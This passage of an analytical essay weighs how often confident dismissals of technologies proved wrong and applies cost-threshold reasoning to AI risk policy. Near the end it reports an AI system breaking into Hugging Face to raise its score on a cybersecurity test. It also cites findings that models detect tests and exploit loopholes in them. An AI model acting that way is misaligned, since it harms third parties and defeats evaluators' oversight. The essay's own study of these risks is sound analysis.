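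The bottom row, which is equivalent to a miss rate, rose from 25% to 65%. Even so, a rejected idea in the later period had only about a 1 in 15 chance of reaching the market.

In the earlier period, the analysts were right 79% of the time. They would have been right 89% of the time if they had rejected every idea unread. But they identified a group of ideas that were eight times as likely to succeed as the rest.

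Rejection may also have caused some failures, since an inventor who takes the advice and stops never sells anything. Åstebro and Koehler considered this problem in detail. If the advice discouraged people with good ideas, the true overturn rate would be higher than 3.6%. But the few products that went ahead despite a D had a median return of −28.5%, so many of the overturned rejections were still sound financial advice.

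Probably none of the 800 rejected ideas transformed society. If so, the results also put a rough ceiling of about 0.37% on the overturn rate for this kind of invention. At that rate, the chance of finding no transformative technology among 800 independent rejections is about 5%, or (1 − 0.0037)⁸⁰⁰, and at higher rates it is smaller still.

### How often warnings of harm were false

People also make the opposite mistake and act on dangers that turn out not to exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined the complaint that cautious regulation produces many such false positives. They searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

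Two of the three researchers describe the test in a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner). A case counted as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The researchers used international scientific reviews where they could, then national ones, and read the journals themselves when there were neither.

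Only four cases passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The costs were mostly economic, although the swine flu programme also caused some deaths.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks. Critics had said acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, for example, but a federal programme found damage to sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude. In roughly another third, the scientific evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that regulators never acted on and measures that reduced one risk while creating another.

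Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to the criteria. Cox argued that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. For instance, Cox said they accepted statistical associations as proof of cause and treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms.

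The standard of proof also makes false alarms harder to identify. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If scientists almost never declare a substance safe, needless restrictions will usually be classed as undecided. A warning that greatly exaggerated a small but real harm isn't counted as a false alarm either.

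The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the undecided cases. Four out of 88 is about 5%. Counting the roughly 29 undecided cases as harmless would raise the rate to 33 out of 88, or 38%, even if every risk that Hansen and colleagues considered real is real.

The 88 cases came mainly from critics who were looking for overreaction, much as Cerf and Navasky looked for failed experts, so the two figures measure how often such accusations hold up, not the share of all warnings that were false. The study also excluded false alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That was reasonable in a study of regulators, but such a claim can still do harm if parents believe it.

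Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but the comparison is unfair. The European Environment Agency's earlier volume deliberately collected false negatives, and although its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution, they received no suitable ones. Nobody has drawn a random sample of warnings and checked how each one turned out.

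### What range the evidence allows

The share of dismissals that were overturned varies with the kind of technology. For independent inventors' ideas, it is probably below 0.4% if "overturned" means that the technology transformed society. For technologies already under serious discussion, it is much higher, but the evidence supports only a wide range of estimates.

The inventors' files provide measured values of *m*/*d*, the factor by which a dismissal multiplies the odds of success. The factor was 0.25/0.79, or 0.32, for 1989 to 1993. It was 0.65/0.85, or 0.76, for 1994 to 2001, so the later rejections were much less informative. The next table applies both factors to three assumed base rates.

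| Assumed base rate | Overturn rate, factor 0.32 | Overturn rate, factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 20% | 7% | 16% |

The base rate affects the overturn rate far more than the experts' skill does. Raising the base rate from 1% to 20% multiplies the overturn rate by more than 20, while replacing the better set of judgements with the worse one multiplies it by two or slightly more.

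More than a third of the technology forecasts that Mullins checked came true on time, and about 45% of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast arrived by 2000. Only some of those were transformative, so a plausible guess is that 10% to 20% of the technologies that serious people expect to matter become transformative. That gives an overturn rate of about 3% to 16% if critics of large technologies judge about as well as analysts of small inventions. Nobody has tested that assumption.

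Wise's results suggest a higher figure, perhaps as much as half, though they cover every kind of prediction that things would stay the same. The AI results that forecasters thought unlikely in 2022 also show that sceptics in a fast-moving field can be wrong far more often than 16% of the time for several years. A reasonable summary is that between one in thirty and one in two confident dismissals of a seriously discussed technology fail. The lower part of that range is more likely when nothing else is known, but the details of a case can change the estimate a lot.

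### A study that would measure it

A proper study would start with archives. Researchers would pick random dates, say from 1880 to 1990, read whole issues of newspapers, trade journals and parliamentary records from those dates, and copy out every statement about the prospects of a new technology. Searching for words like "telephone" or "aeroplane" would not work, because it would find only technologies that succeeded, and the sample has to include devices that have since been forgotten.

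The researchers would keep favourable and neutral statements as well as dismissals, so that they could calculate *m*/*d* as well as the overturn rate.

Two separate teams should then do the grading. The first would decide whether each statement was a confident dismissal, which of the four kinds it was, and how much the speaker knew about the subject. Before this team saw the statements, the researchers would replace the technology's name with a neutral description, since a grader who recognises the aeroplane may read a cautious remark as a foolish one. Some graders would still guess the technology, and they should record when they do. The second team would see only the technology and the date, and would decide what became of the technology.

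The outcome team would need definitions fixed in advance. It might count a technology as having reached the market if anyone sold it, as widely used if a tenth of households or firms had it, and as transformative only if it met a much stricter test. It would apply these definitions 10, 30 and 50 years after each statement.

Repeated dismissals of the same technology are not independent evidence. If fifty newspapers ridiculed Langley's flying machine, researchers should not count the dismissals as misjudgements of fifty different machines. They would have to report the error rate per technology as well as per statement.

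The sample would also have to be large. With *n* dismissed technologies and a true overturn rate *p*, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If *p* is 5%, a sample of 100 technologies gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 8%. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to 2.1 points, but would include only about twenty overturned dismissals. That is enough to estimate a rate, but too few to compare physicists with economists, or claims of impossibility with claims about cost.

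Editors seldom print attacks on inventions that nobody is talking about, so the study would describe technologies that had already attracted public attention. No method of sampling the archives can remove this bias. It is a drawback for a historian of invention, but someone judging a current public dispute needs a rate for that group. Researchers could also sample warnings of harm from the same archives by date and follow them in the same way, whether or not a regulator had acted on them.

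## What separated the wrong dismissals from the right ones

A feature that distinguishes wrong dismissals from right ones is useful only if people can spot it before the outcome is known. The table compares the eight cases on seven features, each as an informed observer could have judged it in the year shown. Where a case had several critics, the row covers one of them or the main group. Only the last column is meant to use hindsight.

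| Dismissal | Kind | Existence proof | Working prototype | Trend | Critic tested it | Commercial interest | Date stated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (Orton, 1876) | Not worth the price | The device itself | Yes | Range growing fast | Not on record | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Aeroplane (Newcomb, 1903) | Impracticable | Birds | Gliders, unmanned models | Longer flights | No | No | No | Wrong |
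| Atomic energy (Rutherford, 1933) | Impracticable | Radium | No | Better machines, output still tiny | Yes, one method | No | No | Wrong |
| AI (Dreyfus, 1965) | Impossible for digital computers | Human brain | Draughts and logic programs | Faster computers, stalled programs | Checked published results | No | No | Right for decades, then wrong |
| Supersonic airliner (Moss, about 1970) | Not worth the price | Military jets | Concorde | Design getting heavier | By calculation | No | No | Right so far |
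| Home computer (Olsen, 1974) | No use for it | The device itself | Yes | Chips getting cheaper | No | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Cold fusion (physicists, 1989) | Physically impossible | The sun | Claimed, not repeatable | None | Yes | Little | No | Right so far |
| Internet (Stoll, 1995) | Little use for it | The network itself | Yes | Traffic doubling yearly | By using it | A book to sell | No | Mostly wrong |

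### Existence proofs and prototypes

An existence proof is a working example, natural or built, that shows a thing is physically possible. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and they fly in the same air as an aeroplane and at similar speeds. They do not carry a person, but Lilienthal's gliders had done so by 1896. The sun shows that atomic nuclei can fuse, but this did not help the case for cold fusion, because the sun fuses nuclei at millions of degrees and the dispute in 1989 was about whether they could fuse without that heat.

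An existence proof is therefore stronger evidence against a dismissal when it meets the condition that the dismissal disputes. Radium releases energy from its nuclei, but nobody can speed up the release, so Rutherford could accept that example and still call atomic power "moonshine". Dreyfus accepted that the human brain shows matter can think, but the brain does not show that a digital computer can.

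A prototype shows whether a machine works, but not whether it is worth having. Moss doubted that a supersonic airliner was worth the fuel, not that one could fly, so Concorde's flight didn't prove him wrong. The telephone and the home computer also had prototypes when critics judged them not worth having, and those critics were wrong. One difference is that a few people had built these prototypes cheaply, and there were still obvious ways to improve them. Concorde took two governments years to develop, and the limits of physics meant there was much less room to improve it.

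### Trends in cost and performance

Of the seven features, whether the technology was already improving best separates the wrong dismissals from the right ones. The telephone, the home computer and the Internet were improving quickly when critics dismissed them, while the supersonic airliner was getting heavier and cold fusion experiments were getting no easier to repeat. Albright's results for computing and communications fit the same pattern.

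A trend counts against a dismissal only if it bears on the obstacle the critic named. Cheaper chips undermined Olsen's case for sharing a computer. Better engines and lighter materials would save fuel in a supersonic airliner, but they save fuel in ordinary jets too, so the gap in fuel use between the two need not shrink.

The size of the gap also matters. If a technology falls short by a factor *G* and its performance doubles every *T* years, the trend closes the gap in

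*T* × log₂*G* years.

Rutherford's laboratory got back about one six-millionth of the energy it used, so it needed 22.5 doublings in efficiency to break even. Even with a doubling every two years, that would have taken 45 years, until 1978. But Fermi's reactor ran in 1942 because fission made the trend irrelevant. Forecasters can treat a steep trend as a sign that a dismissal may soon be wrong, but they can't assume a dismissal will hold just because the trend is shallow.

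### Tests, interests and dates

The physicists who rejected cold fusion had built the cells and tested the particular claim they were rejecting. Newcomb had built no flying machine. Rutherford knew more about splitting atoms by experiment than almost anyone alive, but his experiments covered only some reactions.

Financial interest did not separate the wrong dismissals from the right ones in these cases. Orton and Olsen, who sold products that the new technology threatened, were wrong, but so were Newcomb and Rutherford, who had no such interest. The electricity companies had an interest too, and they were right to dismiss the claim that power would become too cheap to meter. Promoters also have interests, and Boeing had far more money at stake than Moss.

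None of the eight dismissals gave a date by which the critic could be proved wrong. Metcalfe and Krugman did give dates for the Internet, so their predictions were easy to check. Vague timing can mislead even when the speaker admits that the technology may come eventually. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years". He wished the public would leave it out of its thinking, according to the extracts in Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile twelve years later, in 1957. That may count as "many years", but Bush's listeners could not tell whether he meant ten years or a hundred.

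### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted wrong dismissals into two classes. In a failure of nerve, critics have all the relevant facts but do not see what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, critics reason correctly from the known facts but do not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. Clarke put Newcomb in the first class and Rutherford in the second.

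Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints Clarke's chapter on failures of nerve, which includes a 1926 argument by Professor A. W. Bickerton that nothing could be shot to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500. But the fuel does not have to escape, so ten or more grams can burn near the ground to send up one gram of cargo. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for each pound carried. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton. Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity.

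Each of these mistaken proofs treated as fixed something that engineers could change. Bickerton assumed that the rocket would carry its fuel all the way, Newcomb that the larger aeroplane would fly at the same speed, and Dreyfus that people would write a computer's rules. The arguments that held up covered more alternatives. Supersonic aircraft of any shape lose energy to shock waves, and cold fusion's critics worked out what a cell would emit if the nuclei fused in each of the known ways. Before the outcome is known, a reader can check a dismissal by asking which other designs the critic considered. However, the check fails when nobody has thought of the alternative, as with fission. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), a reprint of the chapter on imagination, gives another example. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn what the stars are made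 of, but astronomers later did so with the spectroscope, which identifies substances by their light.

A more serious weakness of Clarke's classes is that both are kinds of error, so anyone who uses them has already decided that the critic is wrong. Clarke did this with cold fusion. In a 2004 foreword to a book defending the field, he classed its rejection in 1989 as a failure of imagination and continued disbelief as a failure of nerve. He also quoted his First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. Both halves of the law were wrong about cold fusion, since they favored Fleischmann, a distinguished scientist who said it was possible, over the distinguished physicists who said it was not.

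The physicist Edward Teller was more careful. Messinger and colleagues quote his remarks to a cold fusion workshop in October 1989, where he recalled Ernest Lawrence's joke that Teller was frequently wrong when he called something impossible. Teller recommended further research for the sake of pure science, but thought it "completely premature" to ask about practical uses.

Clarke's law is also hard to refute because it has no time limit. Clarke wrote that he was concerned only with "what, not with when". He did set a date in 1973, when he predicted that the age of free power was 50 years ahead, but people still paid for electricity in 2023.

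Pointing out that people wrongly dismissed an earlier technology does very little on its own to show that a new one will work. In 1935 the rocket enthusiast P. E. Cleator defended space travel by reminding readers that people had once called flight impossible. The astronomer Richard Woolley, reviewing Cleator's book in *Nature*, replied that the analogy might be misleading and rejected space travel. In June 1989 *Turkey Today, Genius Tomorrow?*, by the US congressman Dana Rohrabacher, made much the same argument for cold fusion. Cleator was right about space travel, but Rohrabacher has so far been wrong about cold fusion.

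### Yudkowsky on how near a breakthrough is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even insiders cannot tell how near a breakthrough like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, is. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction only a 10% chance in 1939. Within about three years, each had helped achieve what he had doubted.

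Yudkowsky's explanation is that experts who say "fifty years" usually mean "I don't see how to do it". They can feel that way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away, two years away, or already made by someone else. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that the whole field of neural networks could do about five years earlier.

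Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that AI would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50% and 60%, and within months a system reached about 70%, still below the predicted limit. Yudkowsky's point was that the panel should not have hesitated, because someone who knows what will be impossible in fifty years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two.

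Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker than his question. He chose Wright and Fermi because their breakthroughs came soon, so he selected on the outcome. Events given a 10% chance sometimes happen, and that alone doesn't show the estimate was wrong. Simon and Minsky were also insiders, and they expected human-level AI decades too early. Yudkowsky grants that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. Together, the examples suggest that insiders' dates are unreliable in both directions, which is consistent with Wise's finding that expertise in a field did not improve forecasts about it. The AI experts in Todd's comparison are a partial exception.

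The title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering questions. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expects no event to do that for AI.

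The researcher Katja Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm also rang, but people with calm companions still stayed in their seats. Grace argues that concern usually builds through ambiguous evidence, discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew this way, without any one decisive event. Grace accepts that embarrassment makes groups too slow to respond. On this view, the sensible reaction is to read the available signs and correct for that bias.

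Aviation fits Grace's account, because anyone who followed the gliders and models between 1896 and 1903 could see progress, as Chanute did. Atomic energy fits Yudkowsky's, because almost nothing in 1937 showed that a reactor was five years away. But the signs were plain once Hahn and Strassmann had published, and many physicists still doubted the bomb.

### Alexander's rock

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes people who are right 99.9% of the time but are no use to anyone. He says that a rock with their answer carved on it could replace them. One is a security guard who hears noises every night and always assumes they are the wind. Another is a futurist who says that every new technology will change nothing.

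A rock dismisses every success and every failure, so *m* and *d* are both 1 and its dismissals leave the odds unchanged. It can still look better than real experts, and it would have looked better than the analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre.

Alexander mainly worries about false confidence. Suppose a technology has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and two experts both say it will fail. If each has examined it independently and each opinion cuts the odds to a tenth, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. If both are only repeating that new technologies usually fail, it is still one in 1,000. A listener who mistakes the second case for the first ends up a hundred times too confident. Institutions may also promote the people who rely on that rule. On Alexander's imaginary volcanic island, the queens reward advisers who never raise a false alarm, and after five hundred years nobody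 studies the volcano.

Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that a rock with one fixed answer written on it is good enough for someone who only wants to be right almost all the time. That is fair for a clerk sorting ordinary patents, but the rock is less useful in a live dispute, where that answer is wrong more often.

Asking what would change a critic's mind can distinguish an expert from someone who dismisses everything. A specific answer shows that the critic has thought about the technology, and gives other people something to check. The US Army's board sent the Wright brothers the same paragraph twice, regardless of what they wrote. Critics of cold fusion, by contrast, specified the neutrons they would expect to see if it were real, and in 1936 Rutherford said that a way to produce neutrons with little energy would open up new possibilities. Newcomb also named a condition for flight,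 a great discovery, but it was the wrong one.

### Two current dismissals

In September 2026, after Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, meaning systems too capable for people to control. He says nobody knows whether such machines are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". In the table, this claim appears beside the continuing dismissal of cold fusion as a power source.

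| Feature | Superintelligence (Newport) | Cold fusion (most physicists) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of dismissal | Impracticable now, perhaps impossible | Physically impossible at the claimed rate |
| Existence proof | Brains, but only for human-level ability | The sun, but only with great heat |
| Working prototype | Systems that beat most experts at some tasks | None that other laboratories can repeat |
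| Trend | Steep on tasks with checkable answers, less clear on others | None in 37 years |
| Tests | Many, with mixed results | Many, nearly all negative |
| Commercial interest | None obvious, though the laboratories have one | Little |
| Date stated | No | No |

Newport's dismissal has more in common with those that failed or expired, mainly because of the prototypes and the trend in test scores. This is a reason to doubt that it will hold indefinitely, but it does not show that superintelligence is coming, or when. Newport also argues that making language models larger will not be nearly enough, and the trend is not evidence against this if the missing innovations concern something the tests do not measure. Newport's argument is weaker against the companies' expectation that AI will design better AI. Newport calls this an idea that futurists have been selling since the 1960s, but the idea's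 age tells us nothing about what today's systems can do.

Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* makes a more specific argument from the physical limits of computation. One limit, according to *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck 2026), is that chips keep memory and processing apart and must constantly move data between them. Dan Fu, who works for an AI computing company, replies that current hardware still has a great deal of unused performance. As in the dispute over Newcomb's scaling law, the important question is whether the limit applies to every design engineers might try or only to current ones, and the features in the table do not settle it.

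Cold fusion was one of the eight cases, so its row isn't an independent test, but it shows how the case for a dismissal can grow stronger with time. In 1989 the absence of a trend meant little, because the field was weeks old. Since then, even people who wanted it to succeed have given up. Physics World reports that Japan's government stopped its funding in 1997, and that the laboratory IMRA closed in 1998 after spending about £12 million. The University of Utah abandoned its patent effort in March 1998. These withdrawals by supporters are better evidence than the doubts of critics who never believed in it. Messinger and colleagues still think scientists are starting to take notice, and they expect a new field that studies how solid materials affect nuclear reactions. That field could succeed without producing any useful power, so the dismissal in the table could still be right.

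None of the seven features measures danger. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball rejects the idea that AI could destroy humanity, which he sees as a story that the AI industry has imposed. His claim, like Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, is about harm rather than what AI can do.

### How little eight cases can prove

Seven of the eight cases have a fairly clear verdict, five wrong and two right. The trend matches six of those seven, missing only atomic energy. That sounds impressive, but suppose a feature were meaningless and a coin toss decided whether each case had it. It would match at least six of the seven verdicts, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Among seven such features, the chance that at least one would do so well is

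1 − (7/8)⁷ ≈ 61%.

The features also overlap. A technology can hardly show a trend before it has a prototype, and critics rarely argue about demand for something that does not work yet. The table therefore contains fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence about each case.

Hindsight affects the entries too. Particle accelerators were improving quickly in 1933, and counting that as a favourable trend would make the column match all seven verdicts. Airliners had roughly doubled their speed when jets replaced propellers, and an observer in 1963 might well have extended that trend to supersonic travel. Counting speed instead of weight would reduce the match to five. Weight looks like the obvious choice now because we know that passengers kept flying in slower, cheaper jets.

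## Unequal costs of error and AI risk policy

Past dismissals can at most suggest how likely the next one is to be wrong. A government must also decide how likely a danger has to be before it acts, and that depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act. Rabi made this point when he told Fermi that a ten per cent chance was not remote if people might die of it.

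### The action threshold

Suppose a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *c* whether or not the danger is real, and it removes a share *e* of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *c* and still face an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/(*eL*).

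The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth its cost. If *c* = 1, *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.2, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer, 5%. A false positive, taking a precaution against a danger that isn't real, wastes 1 unit. A false negative, dismissing a real danger, allows 20 units of avoidable loss but saves the 1 unit the precaution would have required, for a net loss of 19. An official can therefore accept up to 19 false alarms for every real danger, so at least one alarm in 20 must be real.

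| Change from the starting case | *c* | *L* | *e* | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Loss ten times larger | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Loss ten times smaller | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Precaution half as effective | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Precaution removes 1% of the loss | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Precaution five times as expensive | 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 25% |
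| Precaution 25 times as expensive | 25 | 100 | 0.2 | 125%, so never worth it |

The effectiveness of the precaution, *e*, matters as much as the size of the loss, *L*, because halving either doubles the threshold. Arguments about AI are mostly about *p* and *L*, although *e* is often the least certain of the numbers.

A larger loss lowers the threshold for taking a precaution without making the danger more likely. If a danger has a 2% chance of being real, the precaution is not worth taking in the starting case, but it is if the loss is ten times larger. The chance is still 2%, so 49 out of 50 such precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Officials who follow the rule for severe dangers will therefore act on many false alarms, and a count of false alarms, like the one by Hansen and colleagues, cannot by itself show that officials were too cautious. People can also support a precaution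 without expecting a catastrophe, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 1. That suits an insurer covering thousands of houses, whose losses average out, but humanity cannot spread the risk of its own extinction. Small risks also accumulate, so a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. One way to allow for this is to use a larger *L* for irreversible losses.

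Waiting for evidence can also be better than acting at once. With the starting values and a 10% chance that the danger is real, acting now gains 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real and do no harm, people could take the precaution only if they needed it, and would gain 0.1 × (20 − 1) = 1.9 on average. But if the precaution would be only half as effective a year later, waiting would gain 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, slightly less than acting now. In this example, waiting is better unless it makes the precaution more than 45% less effective.

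Precautions can themselves do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic and profits from selling AI, but if his forecast is right, delaying those cures would do real harm. A regulator with the power to block new systems could also abuse it, and a country that slows down could lose its lead to a less careful one. If the expected loss from such side effects is *h*, the threshold rises to (*c* + *h*)/(*eL*). For example, a precaution that adds half a percentage point to the chance of some other loss of 100 has an *h* of 0.5, which raises the 5% threshold to 7.5%.

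These side effects are the basis of the main criticism of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a version under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Some campaigners would go further and forbid any activity until its promoters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this stronger version forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation also carries risks. The threshold formula is consistent with the Rio version, which is limited to cost-effective measures.

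### The argument from past dismissals

The history of dismissals suggests an argument that governments should regulate AI now, before anyone can prove that it is dangerous. Experts confidently dismissed many of the technologies that went on to matter most. If they are also wrong to dismiss the dangers of AI, the loss could be extreme.

The argument's weak point is the step from "important" to "dangerous". People wrongly dismissed the telephone and the home computer, and neither caused a catastrophe. A poor record of dismissals is a reason to doubt anyone who says AI will never become very capable, but it is not evidence that capable AI would cause a disaster. The record is also less useful than it was ten years ago, because test results now give direct evidence of what AI can do.

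Experts' scorn is not enough reason to set *p* at zero, but any higher figure needs its own evidence, such as what AI systems do when people lose track of them. In July 2026 an AI system broke into the software company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its own training in response, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The incident shows that a system can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, though one incident is not enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

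### Pascal's mugging

If *L* has no upper limit, the threshold can fall to almost nothing. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the problem, using a name that Yudkowsky had coined two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But whatever tiny probability Pascal gives to the promise being kept, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

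Some arguments about extinction have the same structure. Suppose extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and a precaution that costs as much as a million lives would remove 1% of the danger. The threshold is then

10⁶ / (0.01 × 10¹⁶) = one in 100 million.

Nobody can tell whether the probability of a new kind of disaster is above or below one in 100 million. A precaution against it might also have a one-in-100-million chance of causing extinction in some unexpected way, and nobody can tell which chance is larger.

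People who worry about AI can reply that their argument doesn't rely on such tiny probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The argument also works if *L* counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. The threshold for the same precaution is then 1.25%, which lies between the two groups' estimates, so the decision depends on evidence about AI rather than on how many people might live in the future.

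However, a precaution changes the outcome only with probability *p* × *e*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *e* is the share of that risk the precaution removes. If a minor reporting rule would remove a millionth of the risk, then even at the experts' 3% it has about one chance in 33 million of preventing extinction. Defending that rule by pointing to the size of the loss is making the mugger's argument, even if the danger is plausible.

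### Unreliable probabilities and the evidence dilemma

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such estimates at all. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no other events are similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate the risk from a physical theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. Distinguishing the two would take hundreds of comparable events.

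Some opponents of restricting AI development point out that, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the more worried experts' estimates of the risk from AI were at least 100 times higher than those of the less worried superforecasters. They think a government needs reasons it can defend to the public, not just a guess, before it restricts people's freedom. They would instead choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

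Their criticism of the numbers is convincing, but a government cannot avoid the decision by refusing to estimate *p*. If it rejects a precaution that is worth taking whenever *p* exceeds 1%, it acts as though *p* were below 1%, and that assumption has no better support than the forecasters' guesses.

The formula is still useful when *p* is very uncertain, because people can calculate the threshold first and then check whether credible estimates fall on both sides of it. If credible estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, a precaution with a threshold of 0.05% is worth taking on any of them, while one with a threshold of 30% is not. The disagreement matters only for thresholds between 0.1% and 10%. This approach is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice, and it means their objection is strongest against expensive measures.

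Better evidence would narrow the range, but it may come too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan a senior adviser, so accepting the dilemma does not commit anyone to a high estimate of the danger. A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm,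 which is compatible with a probability of 0.1% or of 50%.

The dilemma describes drawbacks to both acting and waiting, so it does not settle which to do. Waiting makes sense if good evidence will arrive before protective measures lose much of their value. Szilard and Zinn needed only an afternoon to detect the neutrons from fission, but no equally decisive experiment exists for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Their report also describes "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add particular safeguards if tests find a particular ability. Such a promise requires little of the company until someone finds the ability, and it shortens the delay in adding safeguards afterwards.

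### Five measures on one scale

The table compares five measures under discussion in December 2026, ranging from cheap, easily reversed ones to extremely expensive ones. It sets the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe of that size by 2100. The costs and effects are invented round figures. They cover ten years of each measure, except for the training delay, which happens once.

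The last two columns use estimates from the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster gave AI about a 2% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it a 12% chance.

| Measure | Cost *c* | Assumed *e* | Action threshold | *e* needed if *p* = 2% | *e* needed if *p* = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reporting | $10 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
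| Societal resilience | $100 billion | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Six-week training delay at one company | $2 billion | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
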